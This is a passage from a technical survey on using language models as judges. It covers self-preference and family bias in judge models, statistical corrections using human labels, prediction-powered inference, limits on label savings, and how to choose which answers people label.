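Measuring a judge's bias requires keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge, as in the first and third rows. By this measure, the Qwen and Yi judges show the same bias of 7.6 points. Comparing the first two rows instead makes the Qwen judge look biased by 16 points and the Yi judge look fair, because the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly. With the answers fixed, all four families showed a positive bias, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Correcting for quality with human labels on a subset of the pairs did not reduce the effect.

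In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to self-preference. Eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen line, answered 620 medical questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written each one. The researchers subtracted the rank a judge gave its own answer from the average rank the other seven judges gave that answer.

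All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Simple win rates would have been misleading as a measure of this bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also placed them near the top, so its bias was only 0.97 places. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above just 18.8% of competing answers, so it could have seemed unbiased or even biased against its own answers.

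A similar comparison for model families gave a difference of 1.27 places. But this figure includes each judge's ranking of its own answers, so it does not show how much the judges favoured other models in their families.

Other judges have their own standards, so a model that writes the kind of answer it rates most highly will rank that answer higher than they do. Comparing the judges reveals this difference but cannot show whose standard is better. Ansari and colleagues had not completed their comparison with physicians, so some of the bias they measured could reflect sound medical judgments that the other models missed.

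A judge's ignorance can also be mistaken for self-preference. A model that answers a question wrongly may also fail to recognise the right answer, and so may choose its own wrong answer by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge picks each wrong answer over the right one about equally often, the problem is poor judgment and not self-preference.

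On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B showed almost no self-preference when judging wrong answers. It gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5% of being the better answer, compared with 35.2% for other models' wrong answers. Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers 65.4% and other models' 42.1%, a gap of 23.3 points.

Across 37,448 comparisons from repeats of four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this correction. It disappeared or reversed in 44% of the experiments. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, for example, favoured their own inferior news summaries less than inferior summaries from other models. But large effects remained in some stronger models. Among Qwen2.5 judges on MMLU, the remaining bias grew from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion.

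The correction may also remove too much. If some replacement answers came from the judge's own family, any family bias would raise the baseline and hide part of the self-preference.

The preference leakage score largely avoids both problems. It compares two judges on the same answers, so a student's strength alone does not raise the score, and an uncertain judge's random mistakes do not consistently favour that judge's own student. But like the comparisons by Ansari and colleagues, the score cannot distinguish an unfair preference for a style from a reasonable standard that the generator and judge happen to share.

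### Judges that mark down their relatives

Some judges are biased against their own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 100 prompts and used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to score the answers. They paired answers whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25 points out of 10, showed each pair in both orders, and counted how often each model chose its own answer both times. They then subtracted how often the same model consistently chose a given answer when neither was its own.

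Eight models favoured their own answers, nine were biased against their own, and three showed no clear bias. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answers in 74.1% of cases, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%.

These results depend on whether the paired answers were equal in quality. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when scoring the same answer, more than twice the permitted gap. If they overrated a model's answers, that model would appear to underrate itself even when it scored those answers correctly. People who grouped similar answers by quality agreed with the automatic pairing in 79.8% of a deliberately difficult sample, so the pairs are useful but imperfect evidence.

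Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, separated self-preference from preference for a wider group. They tested three ordinary language models, which write one token after another, and three diffusion models, which refine many tokens at once. Each model rated all six models' answers from 1 to 10, and the researchers fitted this equation to each judge's ratings:

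rating = α + β × consensus + γ × own + λ × group + error

"Consensus" is the average rating from the other judges. "Own" is 1 for the judge's own answers and 0 otherwise, and "group" is 1 for answers from other models of the same type. After controlling for consensus, γ measures the judge's preference for its own answers and λ measures its preference for answers from other models of its type.

Five of the six judges showed self-preference, which averaged 0.38 points in a pooled analysis of all six. The group effect was small and not statistically significant overall, but two judges scored other models of their own type lower than expected: DiffusionGemma gave other diffusion models 0.46 points less, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave other ordinary models 0.21 points less. This does not contradict the evidence for family bias, because models that write text in the same way may have little else in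 common.

Judges may favour related models more because of shared training material than because of how those models write. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, collected about 1.3 million scores from 12 models that wrote and judged image captions. After adjusting for each judge's severity and each writer's quality, they found that all 12 favoured their own captions. Some also favoured captions from related models, as LLaVA-1.5 did with other LLaVA models. The researchers suggest that reused components and overlapping training data are responsible, but did not test this by changing either one.

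Together, the studies suggest that many judges favour related models, but the size and even the direction of this preference vary with the judge, the task and the method. Developers therefore cannot assume that every judge favours related models, or apply the same correction to all judges.

### Choosing unrelated judges and correcting related ones

The most direct remedy is to use a judge with no link to the student's training data. For a specially trained judge, this means checking its base model, its teacher and the models that wrote its training answers. A judge built on Llama and trained on GPT-4's verdicts is related to both families. Developers who mix public datasets may not be able to trace every source, and the makers of many general models do not disclose their training data.

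Agreement between related models is also weak evidence that a verdict is right. *Preference Leakage* shows why a second judge from the same family adds little reassurance. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns against treating a judge's agreement with a related model as independent verification.

A panel of judges from several families can reduce the bias. Koyama and colleagues found that a weighted combination of judges reduced model-specific preferences while still matching human ratings well. But a balanced panel treats the families on it equally while still favouring them over other families. Awuni and colleagues found an average family bias of 6.7 points. On a panel of four judges from four families, each family would gain that advantage from one judge, or about 1.7 points overall, while a model from a fifth family would gain nothing.

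The make-up of a panel can change results. When Awuni and colleagues replaced a balanced panel with one in which a single judge came from the same model family as one of the two candidates, 18.5% of outcomes changed. Not all of these changes reflect family bias, because the judges also reversed their verdicts in 55.4% of cases when the answers swapped places.

Hiding the names of the models does little against a preference for style. When Ansari and colleagues showed the judges which model had written each answer for 200 of the questions, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. But labels can matter in other settings. When Chae and colleagues described a selection as the judge's own, its score was about 0.4 points higher than when they attributed it to another language model, regardless of who had made it. A judge may connect a product name with itself less readily than the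 words "your own selection", and labels may have less effect when a judge ranks eight answers than when it scores one at a time.

Changing the judging procedure gives mixed results. Roytburg and colleagues found that asking judges to reason before giving a verdict reduced self-preference in some models but increased it in several Qwen models. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity), then took the majority. This reduced bias by 31.5% on average among the most biased judges. But their baseline scored each answer on its own, so the gain may come partly from comparing the answers side by side.

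If a related judge is the only practical choice, a developer can try to correct its verdicts. Li and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on human-labelled pairs involving GPT-4 and models trained on its outputs. They measured error bias, which is the rate at which the judge wrongly picks the answer it is expected to favour, minus the rate at which it wrongly rejects that answer. If the two rates are 30% and 12%, the error bias is 18 percentage points.

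| Correction | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Telling the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One correction for all cases | 20.7 |
| Correction estimated from similar cases | 7.3 |

Only the last method, contextual calibration, helped much. It estimates the judge's bias on similar held-out examples and adjusts the verdict accordingly. Applying the same correction to every case made the results worse, which fits the finding that leakage varies by type of question. Paraphrasing did not help, although rewriting answers had lowered the preference leakage score in the earlier experiment.

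According to the paper's appendix, these pairs compare GPT-4's own answers with those of its students. If so, the test may measure self-preference more than preference leakage, and calibration, which worked here, may not work when a judge compares its student with an unrelated model.

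## Checking and correcting a judge with a small set of human labels

A judge can score almost perfectly on held-out pairs from its own training pipeline and still fail on other data. Xu and Gao's smaller fine-tuned judge did so when the shortcut it relied on was removed. The held-out pairs share the training data's label errors, teacher preferences and shortcuts, so a developer needs an independent test set.

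### What an independent test set needs

The labels in a test set should come from people, or from a check such as a known solution or a unit test. Some answers should come from models that wrote none of the training data, including the models the developer plans to judge. The judge should see each pair in both orders. The prompts should be newer than the generators and the base model, so that these models cannot have memorised them.

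Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured how much accuracy judges lose when the answers or the questions change. They divided nine models into a weaker, mostly older group and a stronger, mostly newer one by how often each solved competition mathematics problems. They then trained judges from three base models, using SFT, DPO or both, on answers from the weaker group. All nine judges were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on the stronger group's answers.

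Judges trained on the stronger group's answers did worse on the weaker group's answers in eight of nine cases. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from the mismatch between training and test answers, not just from the stronger group's answers being harder to judge. The judges were also up to 10.2 points less accurate on new questions than on new answers to questions from their training data, and only one of 18 did better on the new questions.

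Independent labels can also reveal what sways a judge. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) compared four judges with researchers' votes on 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions, presenting the answers in both orders. They estimated how much each feature of an answer changed its chance of winning, after adjusting for the other features. A one-standard-deviation increase in the diversity of an answer's citations raised its chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points when people voted and by 5.2 to 7.5 points when the models judged.

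A similar increase in the number of citations lowered the chance by 3.5 points with people and by 12.8 points with Skywork-Critic-70B, the only one of the four models trained specifically as a judge. Part of the difference may be because the people could open the cited sources and the models could not.

### Correcting for the judge's error rates

Human labels can also correct a judge's results. Suppose model A truly wins 50% of its comparisons. The judge confirms 90% of A's real wins but only 70% of its real losses, and counts the other 30% of losses as wins. It therefore reports a win rate of:

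0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%

A million more verdicts would only bring the reported figure closer to exactly 60%. If people label enough pairs to establish the two rates, the developer can work backwards to the true figure:

true win rate = (reported win rate − share of losses counted as wins) / (share of wins confirmed + share of losses confirmed − 1)

= (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 50%

The formula comes from a 1978 paper on imperfect screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. The size of the error depends on the true win rate, so subtracting a fixed 10 points would not work. With the same two rates, the judge's measured win rate would be 45% for a model that truly wins 25% of the time, and 84% for one that wins 90%. A true gap of 10 points between two models would shrink to 6.

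Lee and colleagues tested the correction on six models from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes as the labelled set. The correction moved the estimated win rates closer to the true ones for all six models, but the 95% confidence intervals were wide, at roughly ±9 to ±13 points.

The number of human labels limits the precision because the developer has to estimate the judge's error rates from those labels. The table applies Lee and colleagues' variance formula to the example above, with 95% margins of error in percentage points. The last column is based only on how often people preferred A, without the judge.

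| Human labels | Corrected, 1,000 verdicts | Corrected, unlimited verdicts | Human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±18.6 | ±17.9 | ±13.9 |
| 200 | ±10.3 | ±8.9 | ±6.9 |
| 800 | ±6.8 | ±4.5 | ±3.5 |
| 3,200 | ±5.5 | ±2.2 | ±1.7 |

In this example, the human labels alone give a more precise estimate of how often A wins than the corrected judge does. The correction uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores their direct evidence of A's win rate.

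Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, where none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone. Stronger judges, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came closer to that threshold. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, GPT-4.1 mini was already accurate enough.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels both to estimate the win rate and to correct the judge. People label a random sample, and the judge assesses that sample and a much larger set of unlabelled pairs:

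estimate = human win rate on the sample + w × (judge's win rate on the large set − judge's win rate on the sample)

Comparing the judge's verdicts on the human-labelled sample with its verdicts on the large set shows whether the sample was unusually favourable to A. Suppose people prefer A in 51% of 200 sampled pairs. The judge prefers A in 62% of the same pairs but in only 60% of the large set, so the sample probably favoured A slightly. With the weight w at 1, the estimate falls by this 2-point difference, to 49%. The judge's general tendency to overrate A affects both of its figures, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

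The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels. With a very large unlabelled set, it equals the covariance of the verdicts and labels divided by the variance of the verdicts. For the judge in the example, the weight is 0.15 / 0.24 = 0.625, which gives an estimate of 49.75%. A judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the labels gets a weight of zero, which leaves the human figure unchanged.

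Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that the share of human labels saved is approximately the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. In the example, this share is 0.375, so 200 human labels with the judge are as informative as 320 without it, and the margin of error falls from ±6.9 to ±5.5 points.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on six sets of machine translations. Confidence intervals based only on scores from GEMBA, a language-model judge, were very narrow but contained the true difference between two translation systems only about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. Prediction-powered intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals based on human scores alone.

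With few labels, however, the standard significance test could too often show differences that did not exist. Gao and colleagues recommend a permutation test, which repeatedly flips the signs of the observed differences to estimate what chance alone would produce. They also advise having both systems respond to the same inputs, which made comparisons more precise in nearly every case.

One advantage of the error-rate correction over prediction-powered inference is that a developer can reuse the error rates when the share of wins changes. Suppose A later faces weaker opponents and truly wins 70% of the time. The judge's win rate for A is then 72%, and the correction gives (0.72 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 70%. Prediction-powered inference with the old labels and a weight of 1 would subtract the old error of 10 points and give 62%.

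This correction works only if the judge's error rates stay the same, and preference leakage is one reason they may not. Suppose the judge is related to another model, C, and correctly labels 95% of C's wins but only 50% of its losses. If C truly wins half its comparisons, the judge's labels give it a win rate of 72.5%, and correcting with A's error rates only lowers that to 71%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises developers to justify using one model's error rates for another. It also warns that when two models are nearly tied, a small remaining bias can make the wrong one appear to win.

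### Why a judge saves at most half the labels for the strongest models

Prediction-powered inference saves the most human labels when the judge is much better at assessing answers than the tested model is at producing them. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers are, the squared correlation between the verdicts and the human labels cannot exceed 0.5. The method can then at most halve the number of human labels needed, however many verdicts the developer collects.

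This is because the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge misjudges 10 of the answers. The judge's errors are then as common as the wrong answers the developer wants to count. The table shows three ways those errors could be distributed among the answers.

| The judge's 10 errors | Squared correlation | Each human label counts as |
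|---|---|---|
| It rejects 10 correct answers | 0.44 | 1.8 |
| It rejects 5 correct answers and accepts 5 wrong ones | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| It accepts all 10 wrong answers | 0 | 1 |

The judge agrees with the truth 90% of the time in every row. In the last row it approves everything, so its verdicts do not help identify wrong answers. A judge can therefore agree closely with people and still give an inaccurate score or fail to reduce the number of human labels needed.

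The proof covers right-or-wrong scores and any method that gives an unbiased estimate from randomly chosen human labels without modelling how the judge's errors depend on the prompt. Dorner and colleagues found a similar limit for prediction-powered inference when the judge gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts. A better judge raises the limit. For instance, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, each human label can count as up to four.

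In their experiments, the savings usually stayed below the twofold limit, even where its conditions did not hold. On MMLU, the judge more than doubled the value of each human label only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts nearly doubled a label's value for some models but never fully did. Using probabilities increased the savings, and slightly more than doubled a label's value when Llama-3.1-405B judged its smaller relative Llama-3-70B.

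The limit applies less directly to comparisons between two models. In the earlier example, Model A wins 50% of the time and the judge is right 80% of the time, so the theorem's condition does not hold, but each label counts as only 1.6 labels. If a model wins 50% of the time and the judge's errors are evenly spread, the judge would have to match people more than 85% of the time for a label to count as two. According to *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched 68% of about 55,000 human votes from a chatbot arena. At that rate, a label would count as only about 1.16.

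Lee and colleagues' later results are consistent with the same limit. For large labelled samples, their condition for the error-rate correction to beat human labels alone is equivalent to a squared correlation above 0.5. The correction therefore cannot beat human labels alone when a model is right at least as often as its judge, unless the developer already has the error rates from earlier work.

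Dorner and colleagues point out that savings can be larger where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where a developer has plenty of data to train a specialised judge. Synthetic training data could help in the second case, but only if it makes the judge more accurate on the answers in question. In *The RAT* (2026), which evaluated systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, GPT-4o mini as a judge approved too many bad results, and large numbers of its verdicts could not replace even a modest number of human labels.

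### Screening judges before experts see them

When every label needs an expert, a developer may want to discard unsuitable judges before collecting labels. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (October 2026), DeShong, Kannan and colleagues propose a procedure for this and try it on an AI coach for dental-hygiene students. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 scenarios with feedback. The researchers trained two small models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 of the scenarios and kept 200 for testing.

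Five judges scored the resulting 1,200 answers. Three were local models, which an institution can run itself, and two were hosted commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

| Stage | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the measures | Which qualities a rubric can describe | Seven measures, including correctness, safety and hallucination |
| 2. Audit the scores | Missing, invalid or constant scores | All five judges stayed in |
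| 3. Compare with hosted judges | Whether local judges rank answers about as the hosted ones do | Two of three local judges passed |
| 4. Test for favouritism | Whether a judge favours its own family or its own training data | No judge met the criterion |
| 5. Test the decision | Whether the judges prefer the same coach | No measure showed a clear winner |
| 6. Compare with experts | Whether the judges agree with expert graders | Proposed for later |

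In stage 3, the baseline was the correlation between the two hosted judges' rankings. A local judge passed on a measure if its correlation with the hosted judges was indistinguishable from this baseline, and it had to pass on at least four of the seven measures. Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B each passed on six, and Granite-4.2-30B passed on one.

To test whether judges favoured coaches from their own model family, the researchers compared the scores that each judge gave the two coaches. If the Qwen judge had this bias, the gap between its scores for the Qwen and Granite coaches should have favoured the Qwen coach more than the unrelated Gemma judge's did. On safety, the Qwen judge scored the Qwen coach 0.024 points higher than the Granite coach on a scale from 0 to 1, and the Gemma judge scored it 0.014 points higher. The difference of 0.010 had a confidence interval from −0.024 to 0.045, so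 the researchers did not flag it. None of the 14 comparisons for the Qwen and Granite judges met the criterion for flagging.

Both coaches were trained on Claude's text, so DeShong and colleagues could not tell by comparing them whether the Claude judge favoured models trained on its family's data. They instead checked whether Claude's scores rose relative to GPT's as the amount of training data grew. On correctness, the difference grew by 0.109 for the Qwen coach but shrank by 0.053 for the Granite coach. No measure showed a rise for both coaches, which the criterion required.

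The audit did find practical problems. Of the Qwen coach's answers, 35 ran to the length limit, nearly all with repeated or irrelevant text after the feedback. GPT-6.1 Sol was the only judge to flag hallucinations in 39 answers. The researchers chose the Granite coach for expert review because it led in 29 of 35 combinations of judge and measure and none of its answers were cut off, but they describe this choice as a tentative preference.

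The procedure cannot show that any judge is accurate, since judges with the same bias agree with each other. The hosted judges were also a weak baseline, with a correlation of only 0.34 on safety. A judge passes when the data show no clear difference, so a smaller and noisier test is easier to pass.

The check for training-data favouritism would also miss a constant bias. If 1,000 examples were enough to give the coaches a style that Claude favours, Claude's preference might not grow with more data. All five judges also received Claude's original feedback as a reference when they scored correctness and completeness, so they could all have favoured answers that resembled it.

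### Which cases people should label

DeShong and colleagues plan for their expert review to include the hallucinations that only GPT reported. This is a sensible way to find out whether GPT notices more or invents problems, but the share of those reports that prove correct will not measure GPT's overall accuracy. Measuring a judge's overall accuracy requires people to label a random sample.

Suppose two judges agree on 80% of a large set of pairs. The first judge is right on 95% of the pairs where they agree and 50% of the pairs where they disagree, so its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%. If people label only the pairs where the judges disagree, the first judge's accuracy appears to be 50%. If they label equal numbers of both kinds and take a plain average, it appears to be 72.5%.

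The developer can correct the second estimate by weighting each group by its true share. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more general version of this method for deliberately chosen test items. The correction works only if every pair had some chance of being selected and the developer knows that chance. Weighting cannot correct a sample made up only of disputed pairs, because it contains no information about the pairs on which the judges agree.

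Choosing carefully which pairs people label can make a measurement more precise. With 200 labels, a simple random sample in this example has a margin of error of ±4.8 points. Sampling agreed and disputed pairs in proportion to their numbers reduces it to ±4.1. Labelling 73 disputed pairs instead of 40, and weighting the results, reduces it to ±3.8. This follows the recommendation in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) to assign more human ratings to the kinds of case where the judge predicts human ratings poorly.

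More elaborate selection seems to add only modest savings. In one comparison in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), 144 selected labels gave the same precision as 200 random ones. But *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) found that the apparent benefit of selecting individual items depends on whether the baseline is a uniform sample or one grouped by judge score. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) adds that good selection needs reliable estimates of uncertainty, which a developer often lacks at the start, and that labelling random items at a fixed rate remains useful.

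For training, human time is usually better spent labelling disputed pairs, because at least one judge must be wrong if the pair has a right answer. The Skywork team used a similar idea in its human-guided curation, searching for pairs like those its reward model had misjudged. In *TRACE* (2026), a classifier that finds the causes of failures in human–AI teams needed 300 labels when people labelled its most uncertain cases, compared with 400 for random cases.

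Concentrating on uncertain cases can also fail. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) tested four ways of choosing CVs for people to label when training a sorting tool, and choosing the most uncertain ones worked worst. With budgets of 12 to 120 labels, it found only one top-tier CV, and 82% of the CVs it selected were irrelevant. Neither study trained a language-model judge, and many disputed pairs of chatbot answers may also be matters of taste.

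Labelling only the pairs on which two judges disagree also misses the errors they share. The first judge in the example above is wrong on 14% of all pairs, with 10% being pairs where the judges disagree and 4% pairs where they agree, so this approach would miss two-sevenths of its errors. A developer can set aside a random sample for measurement before choosing any training cases, then use most of the remaining labels on disputed pairs and some on agreed ones. If the random sample later becomes training data, a new sample is needed to measure the next version of the judge.
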